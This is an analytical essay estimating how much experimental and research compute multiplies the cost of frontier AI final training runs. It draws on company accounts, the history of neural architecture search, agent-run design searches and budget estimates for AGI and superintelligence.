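The companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from FLOP, utilization and hourly price. They assumed 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training, lower than the usual 40%, because of the H800's slower links. For reinforcement learning, the article gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. GPU prices ranged from $1.50 to $3 an hour. Denain and Wu recalculated the cost 50,000 times with random values from these ranges. Each time, they applied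 the same utilization and price to all the models, so an error in either one doesn't average out across models.

The multipliers below are the inverse of the shares, and the dollar costs of the final runs are the shares times total spending.

| Developer and spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share | Multiplier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10 | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
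| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8 | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, leaving out the final runs of its video models | $141 million | $17 million | 12.2% | 8 | Denain and Wu |

The last row excludes MiniMax's Hailuo video models because one of them, Hailuo 02, has a large effect on the company's result. Denain and Wu put Hailuo 02's training cost at between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's total, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. Without the Hailuo models, the share could be from 6.4% to 23.5%, giving multipliers from 16 down to 4. These multipliers are biased upwards because the calculation removes the video models' final runs but keeps the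 research behind them.

Z.ai's multiplier is probably too low. The company disclosed only the fees it paid to outside compute providers, so the $216 million leaves out whatever it spent on its own servers.

### Spending is not the same as compute

All four multipliers compare dollars, and a dollar of experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs sit idle between experiments, when jobs crash and while researchers look for bugs. Developers take more care to keep the GPUs busy during a final run. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, its multiplier of 10 in dollars would be 5.7 in FLOP.

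The price of hardware can also distort the comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, OpenAI had about 2.1 billion H100-hours available in 2024. If R&D's share of those hours matched its share of spending, it used about 1.6 billion, and the final runs took around 225 million of them. The multiplier is then 7 rather than 10, because OpenAI's total compute spending averages more than $3 per H100-hour, while the estimate for the final runs uses about $2. Older chips, which tend to cost more per operation, could explain some of the difference.

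Contracts can have the same effect. *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's updated prospectus includes $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements. If a company used its cheaper capacity for final runs and its more expensive capacity for experiments, its multiplier in dollars would rise even though it did no more research.

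A forecaster can estimate the total cost by multiplying the cost of the final run by the dollar multiplier, but should use a lower multiplier to estimate total FLOP.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

No comparable multiplier exists yet for the largest developers' spending in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Roughly half of that compute went to R&D, so R&D compute cost about $8 billion, 60% more than in 2024.

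Final runs may not have grown with it. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier whole-number generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much as the one before. If OpenAI's final runs cost $480 million again, the multiplier for 2025 would be 17. It would be lower if OpenAI also trained a much larger model than GPT-5 that year.

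Dividing a company's total R&D expense by the cost of its final runs would give an even higher multiplier, but that expense normally includes salaries and other costs besides compute. OpenAI's R&D expense was $19 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Using that figure would more than double the multiplier.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, the amount the press reported it spent on training. It estimates the cost of serving customers at $2.7 billion, based on a reported profit margin. The total of $6.8 billion fits the prospectus reasonably well. Anthropic's compute bill was $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, and the growth rate in The Tribune's article implies another $2.05 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth, which is plausible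 for a company growing so fast.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't say what its final runs cost, so their cost can only be estimated by dividing that total by a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 gives about $590 million for the six months, and a multiplier of 4.4 gives $1.35 billion. Both estimates are probably a little high, because some of the internal use has nothing to do with developing models.

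These multipliers may also explain why executives give such high costs for a single model. Jeetu Patel's figure of $3–5 billion looks too high for most final runs, but with a multiplier of 10 it would cover a final run of $300–500 million and all the research around it. This is only one possible reading, because Patel didn't say what he was counting.

### Research for models that don't exist yet

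A company's accounts for one year combine the final runs of current models with research for later ones. When spending grows quickly, this makes the multiplier look higher than it would for any single model.

For example, suppose every model needs research that costs four times as much as its final run, so the true multiplier is 5, and the developer does all of that research a year before the run. If final runs cost $1 billion this year and $2.4 billion next year, this year's accounts will include $1 billion for final runs and $9.6 billion for research. An outsider would calculate a multiplier of 10.6, more than twice the true one. Growth of 2.4 times in a year is realistic, since OpenAI's compute spending rose by about that much between 2024 and 2025.

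Denain and Wu allow one quarter between spending and release, which corrects for only a small part of this. Research on a new training method might begin years before the first model that uses it, and several later models might also benefit. Charging all of that research to the first model would overstate that model's cost, but leaving it out would omit a real expense. Outsiders can't divide the cost among the models because the companies don't publish which experiments led to which models.

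### Necessary or merely affordable

A perfect account of spending would not show how much of it a developer needed. A company with spare GPUs will find experiments to run on them, and some of those experiments will contribute nothing to the released model. Comparing companies gives some reason to suspect this. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, yet both spent most of that money on something other than final runs. If finding a good design took a fixed amount of compute, MiniMax, with its smaller final runs, should have had a much higher multiplier.

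Smaller developers may need less research, though, because they can learn from larger ones. According to Denain and Wu, they could read published papers, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on text it produces. Just knowing that something works saves them from trying the alternatives. A company at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work at scale, so it should have a higher multiplier.

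MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its multiplier is close to OpenAI's. One of Z.ai's models, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, which might mean that Z.ai trained on Claude's output. Denain and Wu give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web. If its video models are excluded, MiniMax's multiplier is also similar to Z.ai's. Data from three companies with such wide error ranges can't settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't claim otherwise.

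By this argument, the first developer to build AGI would have to pay for failed experiments as well as the final run, while a later developer could copy the approach for closer to the price of the final run.

### Whether the multiplier changes with scale

The measured multipliers rise with the size of the budget, from 4.4 at MiniMax to 10 at OpenAI, but this pattern also depends on how much Hailuo 02 cost. In principle, a larger final run could lower the multiplier, raise it or leave it unchanged. A developer that spends $9 on experiments for every $1 on its final run has a multiplier of 10. If it makes the final run ten times larger and repeats the same experiments at the same size, the multiplier falls to 1.9. If all the experiments must grow in proportion to the final run, it stays at 10. It rises if larger models also create new problems that need experiments of their own.

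AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for how AI might develop, projects how a leading company would divide its compute once AI systems do much of the research. Experiments take 35%, synthetic data 20%, training runs 20%, and running the AI researchers 5–10%, with most of the rest going to serving customers. That gives a multiplier of about 4, less than half of OpenAI's in 2024, even though training runs use more than 20 times as much compute as they did that year. These shares are guesses, and the 20% for training may include runs that never lead to a released model, which would make the multiplier higher.

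At the central estimates, R&D compute multiplied the cost of the final runs by 4 to 10. The companies' figures don't separate failed architectures from tuning, data generation and other uses of that compute, so failed architectures alone added less than one order of magnitude to the cost of these models. The LessWrong commenter expected them to add orders of magnitude to the cost of superintelligence.

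## Testing the claim that architecture search multiplies the bill

OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax were looking for better versions of a design that already worked. The LessWrong commenter had in mind a harder search, for a new architecture in case current ones are wrong for AGI, and listed three levels at which developers might look. The lowest is components, such as activation functions (simple formulas that a network applies to its intermediate results) and larger blocks like the transformer, which most current language models use. The next is the network, meaning how many blocks of each type it has and in what order. The highest is what the commenter calls a cognitive architecture, a system of several modules, some of which may not be neural networks. For example, a fast network might pass its output to a controller that routes it according to the network's confidence.

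Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, once gave the example of an architecture with 1,000 settings and ten options for each, which makes 10^1000 possible designs. Developers could try only a tiny fraction of them. If nearly all designs fail, and developers have to train a design to learn whether it works, the failures could cost far more than the system that succeeds.

The commenter suggested two possible numbers of failures. One was 10,000 failed designs, each trained at the scale of GPT-4. The other was a million full AGI models that all fail the test for AGI, though some come closer than others. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable stand-in for a full AGI candidate because the commenter used it elsewhere. With H100s that achieve 460 trillion FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour, the bills are

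10,000 × 2 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or about $240 billion,

1,000,000 × 10^26 = 10^32 FLOP, or about $120 trillion.

The first is less than half of the $567 billion that Anthropic reportedly plans to spend on compute. The second is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The commenter offered both numbers as "what if" examples, without evidence, and also said that any architecture with the essential parts and enough compute might work.

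### Paying for failures by size

Both bills assume that every failure is large. The commenter knew that developers would use smaller models and easier tasks, but pointed out that they would still have to train and test each small model. That's true, but how much it adds depends on how small the models are:

search multiplier = 1 + the sum over all stages of (candidates × fraction of full scale).

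The 1 represents the final run, and "fraction of full scale" means the fraction of that run's compute. Suppose a developer trains 10,000 candidates at 1/100,000 of full scale, retrains the best 500 at 1/1,000, and retrains the best 20 of those at 1/10. These stages add 0.1, 0.5 and 2, so the multiplier is 3.6. For a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the smallest trials take 10^21 FLOP each and the largest take 10^25, about half as much as GPT-4's training run.

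The 20 large trials account for most of the added cost, and the 10,000 small ones for very little. The number of failed candidates therefore affects the cost much less than the size at which they fail. The table shows how the cost changes if small trials are useless and all 10,000 candidates have to start at a larger size. The final run alone costs about $121 million.

| Smallest trial that gives useful information | Multiplier | Total cost |
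| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100,000 of full scale | 3.6 | $435 million |
| 1/1,000 | 13 | $1.6 billion |
| 1/10 | 1,001 | $121 billion |
| Full scale | 10,001 | $1.2 trillion |

Even a million candidates would be affordable if small trials were informative. Training each one at 1/100,000 of full scale would add 10 to the multiplier, bringing it to 13.5 if the later stages stayed the same.

The example with 10,000 failures would also only triple the compute needed. The commenter raised it in reply to someone who thought that 10^29 FLOP would be enough to construct superintelligence. A model at GPT-4 scale takes about 1/5,000 as much compute as a final run of that size. Ten thousand of them would therefore take twice as much compute as the final run, making the total three times the final run alone. To add "many" orders of magnitude, as the commenter expected, the failures would have to be much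 larger or much more numerous.

### What automated searches have cost

Researchers have been automating this kind of search, called neural architecture search, for about a decade. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for a second network that would recognise very small images. They trained each proposed design, and its accuracy guided the first network's next proposals. The search covered 12,800 designs and used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

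The commenter was right at this scale, since the search cost 12,800 times as much as training one candidate. But the candidates were tiny, and the GPUs were slow by today's standards. At 40% utilization, the GPUs would have done around 3 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which would take about 2,000 H100-hours and cost $4,000 today.

Later searches made the trials smaller than the final model. Zoph, Le and colleagues used the same tiny images to search for a small block of layers, then stacked many copies of the best block to make a large network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues used evolution instead to find a design called AmoebaNet. Their program kept a population of designs, repeatedly copied a good one with a random change, and discarded the oldest. It tried 20,000 designs in about a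 week on 450 GPUs. Enlarged versions of the best designs from both searches set records on ImageNet or came close, so in these cases success in the small trials predicted success at a larger size.

In 2018, Hieu Pham and colleagues published a method that avoids training each candidate separately. Every candidate is a different route through one large network, so the search trains one shared set of weights and then tests many routes. The search took less than 16 hours on one gaming GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU time that Zoph and Le's search used. But a route can look good with shared weights and do worse when trained alone. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that choosing routes at random worked about as well as some of the more sophisticated methods, which suggests that much of the benefit came from how people had defined the options in advance.

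The best-known cost estimate for an architecture search is badly wrong, because it priced small trials as if they were full-size. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google published the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer that they found with an evolutionary search. Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would have cost $0.9–3.2 million on rented GPUs, or $44,000–147,000 on Google's TPUs, and that on GPUs it would have released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, including some who had worked on the search, put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. A factor of nearly 19 came from the size of the trials, because the search had used small stand-ins for the final model and stopped training unpromising ones early. The rest came from assumptions about the chips and the data centre.

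None of these searches found a replacement for the transformer, which people designed by hand. Their most lasting result may be Swish, an activation function that a search at Google found in 2017, though others had already proposed it. Llama 3 and many other language models use it. These searches therefore show that thousands of failures can be cheap, but not that the same methods could find something as important as the transformer.

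### Tuning a large model on a small one

Even a good architecture can fail if its learning rate and similar settings are wrong, and the best settings usually change with the size of the model. A developer who doesn't know how they change has to tune the large model directly, and each attempt has to be run at a large fraction of full scale.

Greg Yang and colleagues published a way around this, muTransfer, in 2022. It adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate as the layer gets wider, so that the settings that work best for a narrow model also work for a wide one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the one OpenAI had published. All the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's pre-training, so tuning alone multiplied the compute by 1.07.

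muTransfer doesn't choose between architectures, and a very different architecture might need its own version of the theory. But it makes comparisons fairer. A new design that fails at a large size might have failed only because of its settings, and a developer who can transfer settings from a small model has fewer such failures to pay for.

### Searches run by AI agents

Recent systems use language models to propose designs, write the code and interpret the results. Most of this research is on linear attention. With standard attention, computation grows with the square of the text length. Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size summary, which reduces the computation needed for long texts but tends to lose information.

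*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that beat existing ones. An earlier version of the paper gave the total compute as 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 per experiment. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total would cost about $40,000.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers of rounds and successful designs for a broader system, and adds that the 1,773 rounds produced 1,350 candidates. A candidate counted as successful if it beat DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers. The best one beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the improvement from Mamba2, another recent human design. The commenter is right that most designs fail, since about 92% of the candidates did not beat DeltaNet, but the success rate of one in 13 is much higher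 than one in a million.

*ASI-Evolve* also shows how a search can spend less on failed candidates. Training one candidate fully takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours, and if all 1,350 had needed 100 GPU-hours each, the bill would have been $270,000. The system therefore runs quick tests first and stops candidates that exceed a time limit. The developers also found that starting the system with about 150 notes from 100 research papers helps it improve faster early on.

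A more recent search used far fewer trials. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a budget of 80 attempts to improve on a design called Gated DeltaNet-2. Each copy had a profile in a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes as well as sharing its results. A scheduling rule chose which copy went next, favouring those whose recent proposals had worked but giving extra credit to those with few attempts. Two AI reviewers could reject a proposal before training, and the search also excluded designs that took more than 1.2 times as long to train as the baseline.

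The trials used models with 150 million parameters, and enough text to match the compute of training the older Gated DeltaNet on 15 billion tokens. The researchers then trained the best design at 1.3 billion parameters, with compute matched in the same way to 100 billion tokens. At that size it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category they tested. Using the standard formula, a trial took about 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP and the final run about 7.8 × 10^20, so each trial was 1/58 of full scale. Eighty trials would give a multiplier of

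1 + 80 × 1/58 = 2.4,

and the real figure is lower if reviewers rejected any proposals.

This leaves out some costs. The researchers also ran searches with parts of the system removed to see which parts mattered. If they ran four more searches of 80 trials, the multiplier rises to about 8. They also started from Gated DeltaNet-2, so they didn't pay for the years of research behind it. At 460 trillion FLOP per second, the 80 trials would cost about $1,300 in GPU time, so generating the AI systems' text may well have cost more than the training. If AI systems come to do most of this work, a search budget has to include the cost of running them.

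The table compares the searches whose cost is available. The GPUs range from 2013 models to H100s, so the last column shows scale only roughly and doesn't measure progress.

| Search | Designs tried | GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 12,800 | 22,400 |
| Zoph, Le and colleagues, 2017 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 20,000 | 3,150 |
| Pham and colleagues, 2018 | Routes through one shared network | Less than 1 |
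| ASI-Arch, 2025 | 1,773 experiments | 830 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Up to 80 | 27, calculated for H100s |

Ten thousand failures is thus an ordinary number for an automated search, but paying for them at GPT-4 scale would be new. Liu and colleagues checked their result with a 58-fold increase in compute, but going from one of their trials to a run of 10^26 FLOP would take an increase of about 7-million-fold. The low multipliers are useful to a frontier developer only if results hold across an increase that large.

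### Do small trials find the big improvements?

The best evidence on this comes from past improvements to language models. An earlier study estimated that, because of better algorithms, a developer in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than one in 2012 to get the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to make equally good predictions.

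Most changes made little difference. Together, all the changes the researchers tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient in small models, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the kind of network used for language before 2017). The combined gain was still less than 100 times after adding estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't test, such as better data.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. All the improvements together multiply efficiency by 3,360, which is within a factor of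 6.5 of the earlier estimate.

The other improvement that grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that data should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the newer advice made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 scale. This change and the transformer account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

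This partly supports the commenter. A developer who relied on small trials would have badly underestimated the two most important changes. The 2020 recommendation itself came from small trials, and it was close to correct for models of the size the OpenAI researchers had tested, so more trials at that size might not have revealed the error. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that some designs might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A history of successful ideas would not include these designs, because nobody would have scaled them up.

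But a staged search can underestimate an improvement and still keep it. The transformer was already almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models, so a search that kept the best 5% of its small trials would very probably have kept it. The other changes to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size in the experiments, so small trials are a good guide to them. The remaining problem for a staged search is designs that do poorly when small but well when large.

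A developer can find some of these by testing each design at more than one size. Suppose a new design is 0.8 times as efficient as the old one at 10^19 FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who ran only one trial, at 10^19 FLOP, would reject it. At 10^20 it would be 1.2 times as efficient as the old design, and at 10^26 nearly 14 times, if the trend continued. Comparing the trend lines costs more than a single trial, but still very little compared with a frontier run.

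Researchers already compare architectures this way. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with models of four sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, at five compute budgets between 2 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP. To save compute, the researchers took the results for smaller budgets from partway through the runs at the largest budget. Four runs at the largest budget take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which costs about $1,900 on H100s. Testing 10,000 architectures like this would take about 16% of the compute of a single 10^26 FLOP run, and testing a million would take the same compute as 16 such runs.

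The weakness is how far these results are extrapolated. The budgets cover a factor of 20, and a frontier run is 250,000 times larger than the top one, so a small error in the trend becomes a large error in the prediction. The 352-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in those experiments had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers and data scaling still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the difference between the trends by 25% either way, but the exact multiples are much less certain. This uncertainty is a reason for a staged search to keep its middle and upper stages instead of going straight from tiny models to the final run.

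Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept the dependence on scale but suggest another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it had grown more slowly, they might have found improvements that worked better in small models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also note that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching GPT-2's level of prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so progress at a fixed, fairly modest level has not always been slow.

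### How much compute past ideas took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) adds up the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he counts every model the researchers trained for the original paper. The original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the experiments that compared versions of the design. On H100s at the speed and price used above, that comes to 24 GPU-hours, or $48. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $750. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, though some of that quarter required many GPUs for a short time to show that a method worked on a large cluster.

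About half of the 36 would have been possible for a researcher limited to GPT-2's training compute or to eight H100s. The most valuable change in the history above was therefore one of the cheapest to try. Its benefit grew with scale, but discovering it didn't require a frontier budget.

Barnett's figures underestimate a search budget because they include only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas, early exploration and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They also leave out any unpublished discoveries by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they actually used, which would help fill the largest gap in this evidence.

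The compute used to develop each new innovation is also rising, by about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). On that trend, Barnett expects a typical innovation to take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, excluding innovations that need almost no compute. If an AGI needed 30 such innovations, and each came after nine failures of the same size, the total would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would give a multiplier of 4 for a final run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 1.3 for a run ten times larger. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, which suggests that the compute needed per innovation has been shrinking relative to final runs.

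### When a small version can't be tested

Unlike searches for better linear attention, an AGI search also can't test small models directly on its goal. The commenter imagined a test of tasks that half of people would fail. A model with 150 million parameters would fail them all whatever its architecture, so researchers couldn't use the test to distinguish promising small designs from hopeless ones. They have to use a substitute, such as how well the model predicts text, and hope that the designs that do best on it would also do best on the test when scaled up.

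Substitute measures can mislead the search. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their AI research agents only for better text prediction, the search found designs whose advantages carried over less reliably to other tests. Their main search also rewarded common-sense reasoning and the ability to find a fact in a long text. The broader reward makes it harder to optimise for the wrong thing, but nobody knows which small-scale scores predict AGI. If none do, the cheap stages of the search are useless and the cost moves towards the lower rows of the table of multipliers.

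For cognitive architectures, the commenter's highest level, the problem may be easier than it looks. Developers wouldn't need to train every module again each time they connected the modules in a new way. They could train a few good models once, then try many arrangements of them. Suppose testing one arrangement takes 10,000 tasks at 100,000 tokens each, with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. The test takes

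2 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 2 × 10^20 FLOP,

or 1/500,000 of a run of 10^26 FLOP. A million failed arrangements would take about as much arithmetic as two such runs, though the cost would be higher because GPUs write text less efficiently than they train. So even the commenter's million failures could be affordable if the developer reused the parts. It would be very different if the modules had to learn together from the start, since each arrangement would then need its own training.

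The expensive case therefore requires a design that shows no benefit in small models and that developers can't build from existing parts. Such a design might exist, but the recorded improvements don't seem to be of this kind. A developer could reasonably plan for a multiplier between 3 and 15, while accepting some chance that it will be much higher. Estimates that assume a blind search through all possible designs, like evolution's, are far larger and belong with the budgets for AGI itself.

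### From a $1 million search to a $1 billion search

Shah discussed an extreme version of this search with another LessWrong user, Ofer, some years before the argument about H100s. Ofer imagined a leading AI company spending $1 billion on a single automated search of a slightly new set of architectures. In this scenario, the search finds a complicated design that becomes an AGI after training, even though no earlier search had come close.

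Shah asked why the company would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million first. If researchers work by trial and error, they have no particular reason to expect success at $1 billion and failure at $10 million. Ofer agreed that smaller searches would probably come first, perhaps including one for $100 million, but wasn't sure that one would find anything close to AGI.

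They then disagreed about how rare good designs are compared with nearly good ones. Shah argued that automated search works by gradual improvement, so it would need luck to find a design that any small change would break. If AGI designs are not that fragile, there should be many almost-AGI designs around them, and a smaller search should find one of those first. He also noted that trying more designs has diminishing returns. If each design gets a random score between 0 and 1, the best of 100 designs scores 0.990 on average and the best of 1,000 scores 0.999.

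Ofer replied that real searches don't choose at random, and that a design can be robust and still very rare. If one in 10^10 of the designs a search could produce is an AGI, a search ten times larger is about ten times as likely to find one. Shah answered that almost-AGI designs would be more common, perhaps one in 10^9. Ofer finally objected that some of these might be dead ends that gradual improvement would never turn into AGI.

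Even if each attempt took only 10^19 FLOP, or $12, finding a one-in-10^10 design by chance would cost about $120 billion on average, and a one-in-10^9 design would cost $12 billion. A developer who had to search like this would spend far more on failures than on the final run, even with every trial at a tiny scale. The searches by AI agents avoid this because each proposal builds on earlier results, and their success rates are many orders of magnitude better. But they were looking for modest improvements, which are much more common than a design for AGI would be on Ofer's assumptions.

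Shah seems right about how companies would spend the money. Working up through searches costing $1 million, $10 million and $100 million adds only 11% to the cost of a $1 billion search, and gives the company a chance to stop after each one. Ofer questioned how much the earlier searches would reveal. Shah expected progress to look smooth when plotted against compute, and said that spending more on automated search had so far brought fairly small improvements. Ofer thought such trends were a poor guide, because someone extrapolating from the years before 2011 would have missed the rapid progress in neural networks that followed. If Ofer is right, the company couldn't tell from a disappointing $100 million search whether to give up or spend ten times as much.

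## Setting a budget for AGI and for superintelligence

A budget for AGI or superintelligence is the product of three numbers:

budget = FLOP in the final training run × search multiplier × price per FLOP.

The first number depends on what the system has to be able to do, so a forecaster also has to choose a definition. If the forecaster leaves any of the four unspecified, the budget can vary by a factor of a thousand.

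Definitions of AGI differ a lot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines it as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Byrnes sets a far higher standard, science at John von Neumann's level. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and that finishes about ten times sooner. The experts can use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem. A system that matched experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between Genewein and colleagues' definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

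The table uses a single price of $1.21 per 10^18 FLOP, based on an H100 that achieves 460 trillion FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| FLOP in the final run | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 4 | Multiplier of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | $121 million | $483 million | $121 billion |
| 10^27 | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 10^28 | $12 billion | $48 billion | $12 trillion |
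| 10^29 | $121 billion | $483 billion | $121 trillion |
| 10^30 | $1.2 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1,200 trillion |
| 10^31 | $12 trillion | $48 trillion | $12,000 trillion |
| 10^32 | $121 trillion | $483 trillion | $121,000 trillion |

A multiplier of 1 covers only the final run, and 4 is near the low end of what company accounts imply. A multiplier of 1,000 assumes a search in which researchers learn nothing from small trials. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so most of the last column is unaffordable at this price. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 4 changes the cost less than moving down one row, and published estimates of the compute needed for AGI differ by far more than one row.

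### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to choose a compute requirement is a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. To do this, she looked for amounts of computation in biology that had produced human intelligence, and asked what it would take to match them.

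The smallest anchor is the computation a human brain does as it matures. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second and takes 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) to mature, that is 10^24 FLOP, which costs $1.2 million at the table's price. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute and was not transformative. This anchor is too low, probably because a child, unlike a training run, starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

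The largest estimate comes from evolution. All the nervous systems alive at one time, most of them in tiny animals such as worms, might together do 10^25 FLOP per second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, that is about 10^41 FLOP. At the table's price, it would cost 10^23 dollars, or a billion years of world output. But evolution was not a search for intelligence, and most of that computation took place in animals that were never going to develop it. The figure also already includes the failed designs, so applying a search multiplier to it would count them twice.

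Cotra gave evolution 10% of the weight in her forecast and a human lifetime 5%. Most of the rest went to estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. These depend heavily on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback, which Cotra called the horizon. Some round numbers show why. Suppose the network has 10^14 parameters and needs 20 training examples for each, and that each second of activity takes 10^15 FLOP, tripled for training. If an example lasts one second, training takes

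3 × 10^15 × 20 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^30 FLOP,

or about $7 trillion. If an example lasts an hour, it takes 2 × 10^34 FLOP and costs 3,600 times as much. Nobody knows the right horizon for AGI. Language models avoid most of the problem by first learning from text, where every token gives feedback, and practising long tasks only afterwards.

### Scaling up the models of 2022

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak started from existing models instead. He assumed for the sake of argument that making them larger would be enough to reach AGI, which he defined as a system that works as well as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He asked how much larger they would have to be.

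His rough answer was at least 10 to 100 times, which meant models of about 10 to 100 trillion parameters. One reason was reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step conversation without an error only 36% of the time, and the last few errors tend to be the most expensive to remove. Another was memory, since an employer wants someone who remembers last week and last year, and GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text.

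A larger model also needs more training data, so Barak assumed that cost grows with the square of size. He put GPT-3 at about 100 billion parameters and $5 million, which gives

cost = $5 million × (parameters ÷ 100 billion)^2.

A model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion to train, and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Barak thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never get built, and only the smaller model would cost less than that.

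These prices now look too high. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the 10-trillion-parameter model needs 200 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. That costs $14.5 billion at the table's price, less than a third of Barak's figure. The move to mixture-of-experts designs makes a bigger difference. If the model used 3% of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, training on the same data would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $435 million. That is less than a hundredth of Barak's figure for the same number of parameters, though the model might well be less capable than a dense one of that size.

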